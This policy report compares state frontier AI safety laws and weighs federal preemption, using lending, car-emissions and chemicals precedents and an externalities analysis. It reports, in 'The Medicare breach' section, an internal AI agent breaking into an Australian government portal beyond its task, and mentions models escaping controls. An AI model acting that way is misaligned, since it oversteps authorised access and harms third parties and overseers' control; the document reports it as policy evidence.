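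MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) finds that California's text replaced much of New York's original bill. The copying extends to the preamble. California's legislators declared that they wanted more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on" how careful developers are. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same passage with "and" instead of "but".

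| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue for heavier duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
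| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Duties that a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits |

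Copying California made New York's law weaker in some respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. A developer that broke the law three times could have owed up to $70 million under the original bill, but would now owe at most $7 million. The maximum for three violations in California is $3 million.

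New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports and set up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. SB 53 gives no California agency comparable power over frontier developers. Large developers must register with the New York office and pay for its oversight, and PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* puts the fine for a missing or false registration at $1,000 a day. New York did not copy California's whistleblower protections.

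Illinois combined the two laws and added an annual audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor checks whether a developer follows its framework, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois also copied California's override of local rules.

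California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous whistleblower reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, so Illinois copied these provisions from California. Davis Wright Tremaine instead cites them as stronger whistleblower protection and lists that as another Illinois addition.

The audit requirement in Illinois SB 315 may be based partly on EU law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares it to the outside audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large online platforms. California is at least as likely a source, since both SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 had audit requirements.

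A different bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have let developers meet some of the state's requirements by having a suitable safety protocol and agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's codes of practice. Illinois would have kept its own law but accepted European rules in place of part of it. The clause on equivalent rules in SB 315 covers only federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster.

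### Which way the influence ran

The clearest influence was California's on New York and Illinois, whose later laws repeat the wording and thresholds of SB 53. New York also amended its law to bring it closer to California's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. This is a de jure California effect, but an unusual one, because SB 53 was milder than the bill New York had already passed.

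The EU has influenced California, but the extent is harder to measure. The committee's September analysis lists the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and the experts' report as inspirations for SB 53. But SB 53 uses the computing threshold from SB 1047, and most of its duties have close precedents in that bill or in companies' existing practices.

There is little sign that the Code discouraged states from passing these laws. Illinois is a better test of this than New York, whose legislature had voted before the Code appeared. By July 2026 the Code had existed for a year and two large states had passed similar laws, so another law that repeated them would have added little. Illinois still passed a law, and it included an audit that neither of those states required. Legislators may respond to existing rules by looking for something to add, a possibility that Katzke and Hendrycks's remark about "similar" legislation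 does not rule out.

The record of SB 53 suggests that Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the trade groups' objections explain the cuts to the bill better than the Code does. The Code may still have weakened support for stricter provisions or for bills in other states. Congress may still override all three laws.

### Countries that passed no law

Companies' adherence to the Code cannot show why a country has not legislated. Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law. British users probably benefit from some precautions that developers take for the EU. Ministers might have decided those precautions were enough, or might have had other reasons to wait.

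In February 2025, five months before the Code appeared, the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay close to the Trump administration. The Code cannot have caused that delay, although it may have made it easier for ministers to keep waiting. OpenAI's compliance with the Code is not evidence of crowding out, because OpenAI would have the same reasons to comply whether British ministers were relying on the EU or had lost interest in legislating. A government paper that gave the Code as a reason for dropping the bill would be such evidence.

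## What happened when central rules displaced local safety law in other fields?

State AI laws are too recent to show whether people are less safe after a central rule displaces one. The record is longer for mortgages, vehicle emissions and chemicals, three fields in which the US federal government removed or limited state protections. Economists have estimated some of the effects for mortgages and cars.

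### National banks and predatory lending

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many states restricted predatory lending, the sale of mortgages on terms likely to harm the borrower. *Federal Preemption and Consumer Financial Protection* (Engel and McCoy, 2012) explains that states and cities stepped in because Congress had failed to act. North Carolina passed the first state law in 1999. Such laws limited fees, balloon payments (a large sum due at the end of a loan) and prepayment penalties (charges for paying a loan off early). Some also made lenders check that borrowers could afford their loans.

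In February 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most of these laws. The exemption covered state laws that "obstruct, impair or condition" a national bank's lending powers (OCC, 2004). Independent mortgage companies, which are not banks, still had to follow state law.

The OCC replaced the state duties with federal ones. Its rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), included standards against predatory lending, one of which barred national banks from lending mainly on the value of a home they could seize, without regard to whether the borrower could repay. These duties were less specific than a state limit on prepayment penalties. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, describe the federal oversight as less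 strict and more opaque than the state laws it displaced, because it relied partly on non-binding guidelines and bank examinations.

Lenders also moved to the lighter regime. Ding and colleagues report that JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters after the rule, and that national banks bought independent lenders. In states with predatory lending laws, lenders that federal rules exempted from those laws made 16 percent of high-cost loans in 2004 and 46 percent in 2007. The state laws remained in force but covered a shrinking share of these loans.

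### What happened to the loans

Ding and colleagues tested whether the exemption led to more defaults. They studied about 1.07 million subprime and similar mortgages that lenders made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They compared the national banks' loans with those of the independent mortgage companies, because if both worsened equally, the housing market was the likelier cause. They also adjusted for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other influences.

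Before the rule, the odds of default on a national bank's fixed-rate refinance loan were 0.653 times as high in states with a strong law as in other states. For loans made in 2005 and 2006, the ratio was 0.786, which is 20 percent higher. The same ratio for independent companies barely changed, from 1.001 to 1.003. Dividing the first change by the second gives an increase of 20 percent, which the study attributes to the exemption.

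| Type of loan | Estimated effect on odds of default, loans made in 2004 | Loans made in 2005–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Refinance, fixed rate | +20% | +20% |
| Refinance, adjustable rate | +1% | 0% |
| Home purchase, fixed rate | +2% | −10% |
| Home purchase, adjustable rate | −23% | −31% |

Of every 1,000 fixed-rate refinance loans that national banks made in these states in 2005 and 2006, 87 defaulted. The estimate implies that about 74 would have defaulted without the exemption.

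The increase appears clearly in only one of the four loan types. Ding and colleagues point out that most state laws restricted refinancing more than home purchases, so the exemption changed less for buyers. This would explain an effect near zero for purchase loans, but not a 31 percent fall. Something else must have made the two groups of lenders diverge in the purchase market, and it could have distorted the refinance estimates too.

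The method also makes little use of states without strong laws, because they are the baseline for both groups of lenders and cancel out when the study divides one change by the other. For adjustable-rate refinance loans, the published figures allow a stricter comparison, which also subtracts how national banks changed relative to independent companies in those states. It gives an increase of about 22 percent for loans made in 2004 and none for 2005–2006. The peer-reviewed version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (2012), describes its results as most robust for adjustable-rate refinance loans, where the 2010 report had found almost no effect. The evidence that the exemption made refinancing riskier is therefore fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

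*National Banks Made Riskier Loans That Worsened Foreclosure Crisis, Study Shows* (2010), a Columbia Law School announcement, reports that the share of national banks' fixed-rate refinance loans with a risky feature rose from 11 to 29 percent in states with strong laws from which the banks were exempt. The study, funded by the school's programme for state attorneys general, also shows a rise from 28 to 45 percent in other states, where there were no such laws to escape. Most of the increase in percentage points would therefore probably have happened anyway, although the share grew much faster in proportion where the exemption had removed a law.

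The exemption also affected lenders it did not cover. Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2016), in *Partial Deregulation and Competition*, found that national banks responded by making more loans with prepayment penalties. Where these banks had a large share of the market, their competitors turned to risky features that state law did not restrict, such as interest-only payments. The exemption therefore probably led the independent companies that Ding and colleagues used as a benchmark to take more risk, which would make the estimated effect too low.

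The exemption also had benefits, at least for a while. Di Maggio and Kermani (2017) estimate in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* that it raised annual lending by 11 percent in 2004–2006, and they link the extra credit to faster growth in house prices and local employment. The extra credit reduced late payments during the boom but increased them in the bust. Someone who evaluated the exemption using data only through 2006 could have concluded that it made borrowers safer.

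None of these studies shows that the exemption caused the financial crisis. Independent companies made 60 percent of the loans in Ding and colleagues' sample. State law still applied to these companies, but their loans defaulted more often than the national banks' loans.

### Congress's correction

Congress narrowed the OCC's power in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, more than six years after the exemption. Under the resulting section of the U.S. Code, *State law preemption standards for national banks and subsidiaries clarified*, a state consumer finance law that does not discriminate against national banks is preempted only if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" a bank's powers, or if another federal law preempts it. The OCC must examine state laws case by case, support each preemption finding with substantial evidence, and review the finding at least every five years. It must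 consult the federal consumer finance bureau before extending a finding to similar laws in other states. The banks' subsidiaries lost their exemption unless they were national banks themselves. State attorneys general may sue national banks to enforce valid state law.

These conditions made a blanket exemption much harder but did not end disputes. The OCC (2026) determined that federal law preempts a New York law requiring banks to pay interest on money that borrowers set aside for taxes and insurance, and it extended the finding to equivalent laws in 13 other states and territories. The determination took effect on June 18, 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC finalizes rules confirming preemption of state mortgage interest on escrow laws* (2026). The OCC notes that federal appeals courts disagree about such laws, since one has found them preempted and two have not. The OCC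 could cover all 14 laws in one finding because Dodd-Frank lets it treat laws with equivalent terms together. A similar procedure for AI could cover the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois at once, because they share so much text.

### California's cars

Federal law allows only California to write stricter vehicle emissions rules than the national ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a survey of past technologies for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, trace this exception to smog over Los Angeles. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s. Carmakers argued that California was a special case, then asked for national standards when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered limits too. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules for new vehicles but let California apply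 for a waiver.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant the waiver unless one of a few grounds for refusal applies, such as California not needing its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions". Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly. A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of rules. The arrangement lets one state experiment, but other states, such as Ohio, cannot set a limit between the federal and Californian ones.

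In the 2000s, 14 states including California planned to limit greenhouse gases per mile from new cars. The federal government already required each carmaker's fleet to meet an average standard for fuel economy, which largely determines how much carbon dioxide a car emits. A carmaker that sold cleaner cars in those states could therefore sell dirtier ones in other states and still meet the federal average.

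Suppose the federal rule lets a carmaker's new cars emit an average of 300 grams per mile, and half of its sales are in the stricter states. If those states lower their limit to 260 grams, the carmaker can sell cars that average 340 grams everywhere else and still meet the federal rule, because its national average stays at 300. A carmaker would have reason to do this unless it was already well below the federal limit.

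Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2009), in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations*, estimated this leakage with a simulation of the car market. They found that increased emissions elsewhere would offset 70 to 80 percent of the reductions from new cars in the 14 states. Part of the offset comes from used cars, since people may keep an old car longer if new ones cost more. In the published version (2012), they estimated that the cost per ton of avoided emissions is about twice what it would seem without leakage.

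The modelled conflict between state and federal limits mostly did not happen. In 2009 the Obama administration, California and the carmakers agreed on national greenhouse gas limits close to California's, which made the federal rule stricter. The state plans may have reduced emissions more by prompting that agreement than they would have as separate rules.

This kind of leakage depends on the federal rule using an average. Goulder and the economist Robert Stavins conclude that it can usually be avoided if the federal policy does not let manufacturers average their performance across states. A federal AI rule that applied to each model separately would involve no such average. If federal law required every frontier model to pass a test for help with biological weapons, and California required a harder test, passing California's test would not entitle a developer to release a more dangerous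 model in Texas. But a federal limit on a chatbot's average rate of harmful answers across all American users would allow leakage, because the developer could filter more answers in California and fewer in Texas.

California's waiver has also proved less secure than a right to exceed a federal minimum. The first Trump administration withdrew the waiver for greenhouse gases in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions of Congress that cancelled newer waivers, including one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. States that had copied the plan also lost the power to enforce it.

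Congress cancelled California's waivers using a procedure for cancelling recent agency rules, although its own auditors had advised that a waiver is not a rule. California and ten other states sued the day Trump signed the resolutions. Unless a court sides with the states, the EPA cannot grant substantially the same waivers again without a new statute. The resolutions did not repeal California's general right to apply for waivers.

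### Chemicals and the pause

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over industrial chemicals, but the agency restricted few of those already on the market. States banned some of the others themselves. In 2016 Congress required the EPA to evaluate chemicals and, in exchange, limited what states may do about a substance under review.

Once the EPA has given a chemical high priority and published the scope of its evaluation, states may not adopt new restrictions on it. This pause ends when the EPA publishes the evaluation or misses its legal deadline. The agency has three years from the start of an evaluation and can extend that by six months. Earlier state restrictions remain enforceable during the pause, and a state that formally proposed a new restriction early enough can get an exemption.

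After the pause, if the EPA finds no unreasonable risk, states generally may not restrict the uses it examined. If it finds one, states may act until a federal rule takes effect, and that rule then generally displaces theirs. The pause therefore limits state law temporarily without adding any federal protection, while the later limits usually replace a state safety duty with a federal one.

In December 2019 the EPA gave 20 chemicals high priority, including formaldehyde and several plastic softeners. Its evaluations were due by June 2023 at the latest, but it had not completed any of them by then. States still regained the power to restrict the chemicals, because the law ended the pause at the deadline even if the agency had not finished. If the law had suspended state action until the agency finished, the delay would have extended the pause. The same choice about how to end a pause arises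 for AI in plans such as the three-year freeze proposed in June 2026.

States also kept passing laws on chemicals that the pause did not cover. The pause did not apply to the first ten substances the EPA evaluated under the new law, including 1,4-dioxane, a probable carcinogen found in some detergents. New York limited 1,4-dioxane in household and personal care products in December 2019, while the EPA was still evaluating it. Maine in 2021 and Minnesota in 2023 passed broad bans on products with intentionally added PFAS, a large family of long-lasting chemicals that was not on the EPA's high-priority list.

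These laws show that states can keep passing laws in the rest of the field during a pause on listed substances. We can't tell from them how many restrictions on the 20 chemicals states would have passed without the pause. The 2016 law also lets states keep requiring companies to report information about a chemical under review. A pause on the same terms for AI would leave California's incident reporting in place, whereas section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar new state reporting duties.

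### When Congress has overridden the states

Fu and Phillips-Robins examine a wider range of fields, including aviation, food labels, medicines and nuclear power. They find that Congress seldom preempts state law without a federal replacement and seldom takes over a whole policy area. They add that the Supreme Court lets Congress forbid states to legislate in a field only if Congress also regulates the private companies or people concerned. The ten-year AI moratorium proposed in 2025 would have been unusual on this record.

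Airlines are a partial exception. In 1978 Congress reduced federal control of the industry and barred states from regulating fares, routes and services, so that neither federal nor state government would set prices. Federal safety rules for airlines remained in force. A supporter of the moratorium could cite this as successful preemption for the sake of a freer market, but the moratorium had no equivalent to those safety rules.

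A central rule can also be much weaker than the local law it displaces. In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect in 2016, President Obama signed a statute that barred such state laws and set what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a far weaker federal standard. They defend the outcome because experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk. Replacing a state law with a weaker federal one would be harder to defend if the state law addressed a serious danger.

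Diverging state laws have seldom led to preemption on their own. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that preemption also requires companies to be serving a national market in which the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. Federal action has been most likely after conflicting laws began to multiply but before states became attached to them. Nutrition labeling followed this pattern. Manufacturers faced a wave of state bills around 1990 and, in exchange for uniformity, accepted demanding federal rules that states could enforce but not change.

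In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins thought a single federal rule made the most sense for AI model development, but that conflicting state laws had not yet appeared. The three state frontier laws enacted since then differ in places, but a developer can satisfy them all by following the strictest version of each duty. By the survey's standards, the case for preemption is stronger now that there are more state laws, but still incomplete because there is not much direct conflict between them.

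### Gains from uniform rules

The car study gives the clearest estimate of how much uniform rules can save. In an earlier version, Goulder and colleagues calculated that the 14-state plan would cost about 72 percent more per gallon of fuel saved than an equivalent tightening of the federal standard. Much of this difference comes from leakage, so it does not measure a company's cost of following two sets of rules.

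Uniform lending rules can increase access to credit. Colleen Honigsberg and her co-authors studied a court ruling that exposed some online loans to state caps on interest rates, and found that lending to higher-risk borrowers fell in the affected states. Whether that harmed those borrowers depends on whether they could have repaid the loans.

State predatory lending laws seem to have generally cost borrowers little. *Predatory Lending Laws and the Cost of Credit* (Pennington-Cross and Ho, 2008) links them to modestly higher costs for fixed-rate loans and modestly lower costs for adjustable-rate ones. ICLE's *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) argues from economic theory that a patchwork of conflicting state rules greatly increases compliance costs. The mortgage evidence suggests the size of this cost needs checking in each field, even when dozens of states have different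 laws.

A single regulator can also be slow. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse the federal agencies that regulate medicines and nuclear power of delaying useful products far more than safety justifies. Companies that want preemption so they can move faster may therefore be disappointed.

### How far the cases apply to AI

These three cases can show how displacement causes harm, but not how often it does. They are a small sample from one country, and people remember them partly because the conflict between levels of government was so visible. Fields where a central rule worked from the start produce fewer disputes and less data. For example, if no state ever had its own air traffic rules, researchers cannot estimate what the federal rules displaced.

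The default figures from lending are also of limited use for predicting what would happen in frontier AI. A state mortgage law mainly protects borrowers in that state, while an Illinois audit could uncover a flaw in a model that people use everywhere. Displacing a state AI law could therefore affect the whole country if that law is the strictest, or hardly anyone if it merely repeats another state's law.

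The effect on AI safety would also be harder to measure. Researchers could study hundreds of thousands of mortgages and see within a few years which ones failed. Catastrophes from AI models should be very rare under either level of government, so several years without one would be weak evidence of the law's quality. The OCC's exemption also left independent lenders under state law, so researchers could compare them with the exempt ones, but a federal frontier statute would probably cover every large developer at once.

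More frequent events, such as late incident reports or the safety problems that auditors find, would make better evidence. If Congress displaced the Illinois audit requirement only after the first audits in 2028, researchers could compare the state audits with later federal audits of the same companies.

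## Which harms and costs from frontier AI need a central rule?

The strongest reason for a central rule is that local governments tend to ignore harm to people who live elsewhere. Economists use the term "externalities" for harms, costs and benefits that fall outside the jurisdiction making the decision. Frontier AI produces large externalities, while many everyday uses of AI mostly affect people nearby.

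### The decentralisation theorem

In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates set out the standard argument for local decisions, known as the decentralisation theorem. It holds that local governments will serve their residents at least as well as a central government if centralisation saves no money and no jurisdiction's choices affect its neighbours. Koethenbuerger (2007) points out in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* that the argument also assumes the central government can only impose the same policy everywhere.

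A uniform policy can cost some places far more than others. In 2000 the EPA cut the permitted level of arsenic in American tap water by 80 percent. According to Oates, in *Environmental Federalism*, compliance would cost under $1 per household a year in a large district such as New York City, but over $300 in the smallest rural districts. The EPA expected the rule to save 20 to 30 lives a year nationwide. Oates thought the rule might make sense for large districts, but that small ones could save more lives by spending the money on cancer screening.

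In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) classifies pollution by where its effects fall. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so only total emissions matter and a central government should set the limit. Local refuse affects little beyond the town that produces it, so the town can decide for itself. Most pollution falls in between, because it harms both the place that emits it and some of its neighbours. For these cases, Oates favours some central intervention but warns that a uniform standard is seldom efficient.

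Koethenbuerger tested this trade-off in a model of two regions that want different amounts of a public service. Each region also gets a fraction of the benefit from the other's spending. He found that a uniform central policy does better than local choice only if that fraction is large enough, and that local choice does not become better again at higher fractions.

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is about as dangerous to people in Utah as to people in Illinois, so a uniform rule on that risk loses little by ignoring local differences. Parents in the two states may disagree much more about whether a chatbot should teach their children, so a uniform rule on that question could lose more.

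### Do jurisdictions race to the bottom?

Supporters of central rules also argue that states weaken their standards to attract business, even when the harm falls within their own borders. In this "race to the bottom", each state gains by undercutting the others, but all of them end up with lower standards than they want.

*The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, by the law professor Richard Revesz (1997), rejects this as a general argument for federal minimum standards. Revesz compares states to shops that sell companies the right to locate there, in return for paying taxes and following regulations. Competition between shops is usually good for society, and he sees no obvious reason why competition between states should be different.

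He relies on a model by Oates and Robert Schwab in which states compete for investment. A state that relaxes its pollution limit attracts companies and raises wages, but its residents breathe dirtier air. The state therefore stops relaxing the limit when the extra wages are no longer worth the extra pollution. The result is efficient if states are small, do not act strategically and can use the right taxes.

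Real states often don't meet these conditions, but Revesz argues that the resulting standards could be too strict as well as too lax. A state that relies on taxing companies may relax its pollution limits to attract more of them, while a state that subsidises companies may tighten its limits to pay fewer subsidies. Lax limits call for a federal minimum, and overly strict ones call for a federal maximum. He adds that if states really were racing to attract companies, a federal pollution rule would not end the race, because they could weaken worker safety instead.

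Saleska and Engel (1998), in *Facts Are Stubborn Things*, accuse Revesz of substituting a presumption for facts. Engel had surveyed state regulators and others who influence environmental standards, and found that a substantial minority of states relaxed their standards to attract industry. Other studies had found that these standards hardly affect where companies locate, so the states seemed to be giving up clean air and water for almost no gain in industry. Revesz replied that a small effect on location might still be worth having, and that the original standards might have been too strict.

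Later evidence is mixed. *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism* (Oates 2002) reviews studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more responsibility for the environment. None found a fall in spending on pollution control or in environmental quality. But *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* (Konisky and Woods) examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal mining and air pollution rules and found the pattern that race-to-the-bottom theory predicts. States may therefore keep strict rules but compete by enforcing them weakly.

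Competition between states can also turn a federal minimum standard into a maximum. Many states have passed laws that stop their own environmental agencies from exceeding federal standards, and *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods 2021) finds that economic competition helped these laws spread. A federal minimum for frontier AI could also become a maximum if states promised developers never to exceed it.

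A race to the bottom over AI is most likely where a developer can escape a rule by moving. If Illinois requires an audit for every model offered to its residents, a developer can't avoid the audit by moving its offices to Texas. But a state rule on data centre security may bind only data centres inside the state, so a developer could avoid it by building elsewhere. The race argument therefore supports central rules on physical security and training more than central rules on the sale of finished models.

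### When a jurisdiction gains by acting alone

A jurisdiction that considers only its own residents will adopt a safety measure if *s* × *L* > *c*, where *L* is the worldwide loss that the measure avoids each year, *s* is the jurisdiction's share of that loss, and *c* is the cost to its residents.

Suppose a measure costs California firms $1 billion a year, Californians bear the whole cost, and the harm it is meant to prevent would fall equally on everyone in the world. California has about 0.5 percent of the world's people, and the United States has about 4 percent.

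| Worldwide loss avoided each year | California's share | United States' share | Who gains by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | $400 million | Neither |
| $50 billion | $250 million | $2 billion | The United States |
| $250 billion | $1.25 billion | $10 billion | Both |

The avoided loss is an average over good and bad years. A measure that cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one percentage point would avoid $50 billion a year. The United States would gain from a measure that avoided more than $25 billion a year, but California would gain only if the measure avoided more than $200 billion a year.

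When the avoided loss is $10 billion, the world would gain $9 billion after costs, but neither government has a selfish reason to act. Even Congress represents too few of the people who would benefit. An international agreement could help if other countries accepted similar duties for their own developers or shared the cost.

The results depend heavily on how the harm is distributed. If losses were proportional to economic output instead of population, the United States would bear about a quarter of them and California a little under 4 percent. The United States would then act even in the $10 billion case, and California would act in the $50 billion case.

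### Why California legislated anyway

California passed SB 53 although most of the people it protects live elsewhere, probably because the law costs little. Large developers were already doing some of what it requires. If the law costs Californians $10 million a year and they would bear 0.5% of the worldwide losses it prevents, the state gains as long as those losses exceed $2 billion a year.

Californians also bear only part of the cost of regulating California firms, because many shareholders and customers live elsewhere. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, explains that a state can gain by setting overly strict rules if companies cannot easily leave and outsiders own part of them. If Californians bore only a fifth of the $1 billion cost in the example, they would pay $200 million to avoid $250 million of harm in the $50 billion case, so California would act.

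Legislators may also have expected other states to copy the law, which would extend it to more developers at little extra cost to California. And voters may care about people elsewhere. It is unclear how much each reason mattered.

The decision rule better explains which duties states choose. California dropped the audit requirement from SB 53. Illinois adopted one, and because few if any frontier developers are based there, it could expect outsiders to pay for most of the audits. But lobbying by California's technology companies would produce the same pattern, so the comparison does not prove that either legislature weighed costs and benefits in this way.

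### Which effects cross borders

Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI systems are software, so anyone who has one can copy it without limit. An attacker can therefore repeat a harmful use quickly and in many places. The table sorts the main effects of AI by how much of the harm or benefit falls outside the state where a decision is made.

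| Effect | Who is affected elsewhere | Case for a central rule |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Possible victims in any country | Strong |
| Loss of control over a model | Anyone whose systems the model can reach | Strong |
| Theft of model weights | Anyone the thief attacks with a copy | Strong |
| Pressure to match less careful rivals | The users of every competing model, and the public | Strong |
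| Information about incidents | Developers and governments that could prevent a repeat | Strong |
| AI in hiring | Few people, unless they apply from another state | Weak |
| AI in schools | Few people | Weak |
| AI in local policing | Visitors and people wrongly matched to a crime | Weak |
| Siting of data centres | People who share the power grid or water supply | Weak, except for shared resources |

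Competitive pressure is an externality because when one developer rushes, the others lose more by being careful. If a company in one country tests a model for three months while a rival in another country releases a similar one immediately, the first company may lose customers, and next time it may test for only one month. A rule that covered both companies would remove the disadvantage of being careful.

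Information about an incident is useful far beyond where it happened. If an agency in Illinois learns how a model escaped its controls, developers everywhere can use the lesson. Revesz similarly argues that there is little reason for every state to repeat the research on how harmful a pollutant is, even if the states then set different limits. Ball adds that AI developers could break antitrust law by sharing safety information directly with each other, so they may need a government or private body to pass it on.

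Some effects do not fit neatly into either group. A school district can choose its own AI tutor, but if the tutor runs on a frontier model, the district cannot check how the developer secured that model. A central rule could cover the model's security while the district decides whether children should use the tutor. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, would similarly leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give the federal government catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Fraud is a doubtful choice for the states, since a scammer can use AI to target people across the country.

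A central rule also has to address harms that cross borders. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to federal limits on pollution in local air, which a state could meet by building taller chimneys that sent its pollution elsewhere. Revesz reports that the United States had two chimneys taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. An AI law that counted only harm to Americans could fail in the same way if developers responded by testing risky agents on foreign websites.

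### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent harmed a foreign government's system in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. It read program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

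The damage was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The case is evidence that an agent's actions can cross borders without anyone intending it, but it is only weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

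The delay in reporting is more worrying. The breach happened on June 19, Australian time, and OpenAI had documented it internally by August 12. It did not tell Australia until September 10, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

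Australia can deal with part of this problem itself. It can secure its websites, prosecute hacking and require companies that sell AI there to report incidents. The government is considering a reporting duty, which OpenAI said it would welcome, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. But Australia would find it much harder to supervise an AI agent that a company runs internally in the United States.

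American law might not fill the gap. Even if the FRONTIER Act covered a breach like this one, the developer would report it to the Commerce Department, and Australia would find out only if American officials passed the report on. For harms of this kind, a useful central rule would require developers to notify the affected government directly, wherever it is.

### Costs that cross borders

The cost of complying with a safety law can also fall on people who had no say in it. If Illinois requires an extra test, a developer in California pays for it and may pass the cost on to customers in Ohio. Illinois has a reason to require too many tests if it gets some of the benefit and pays almost none of the cost.

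Suppose the test costs people outside Illinois $100 million a year. If it avoids $1 billion of losses worldwide each year, it is worth having, even though outsiders pay for it. If it avoids only $40 million, the world loses $60 million, but Illinois, with about 0.15 percent of the world's population, still avoids about $60,000 of harm at no cost to itself. A critic of the Illinois rule therefore has to show that its total cost exceeds its total benefit, not just that outsiders bear the cost.

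The best-known figure for the cost of differing state laws comes from CCIA, a technology trade group that favours preemption and, CFO Dive notes, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would leave the federal budget about $600 billion better off from 2026 to 2035. The figure does not measure what companies spend on compliance.

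About $39 billion of the estimate comes from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that uniform rules would increase contractors' use of AI by 20 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 percent gain on $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and its basis is much weaker. CCIA takes an estimate by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US output by 1.5 percent by 2035. It then credits the whole increase to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained. But CCIA argues only that state laws would slow AI adoption. If preemption accounted for 20 percent of the gain, the share CCIA uses for contractors, the extra revenue would be about $112 billion.

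Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same author, had put the total saving at up to $269 billion, using different assumptions about productivity and growth. The later estimate was more than double that, and the number of state laws had not changed enough to explain the increase.

Other available figures also come from opponents of state regulation and concern other laws. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's original AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. That law, since replaced, dealt with discrimination.

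There appears to be no independent estimate of what differing frontier AI laws cost. A rough calculation suggests the direct cost would be far below CCIA's figure. If ten developers each bought 50 state audits a year at $1 million apiece, they would pay $5 billion over a decade. Audits could cost several times more, but only one state requires one so far. The indirect cost could be larger if the laws delayed useful models.

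### What justifies a floor and what justifies a ceiling

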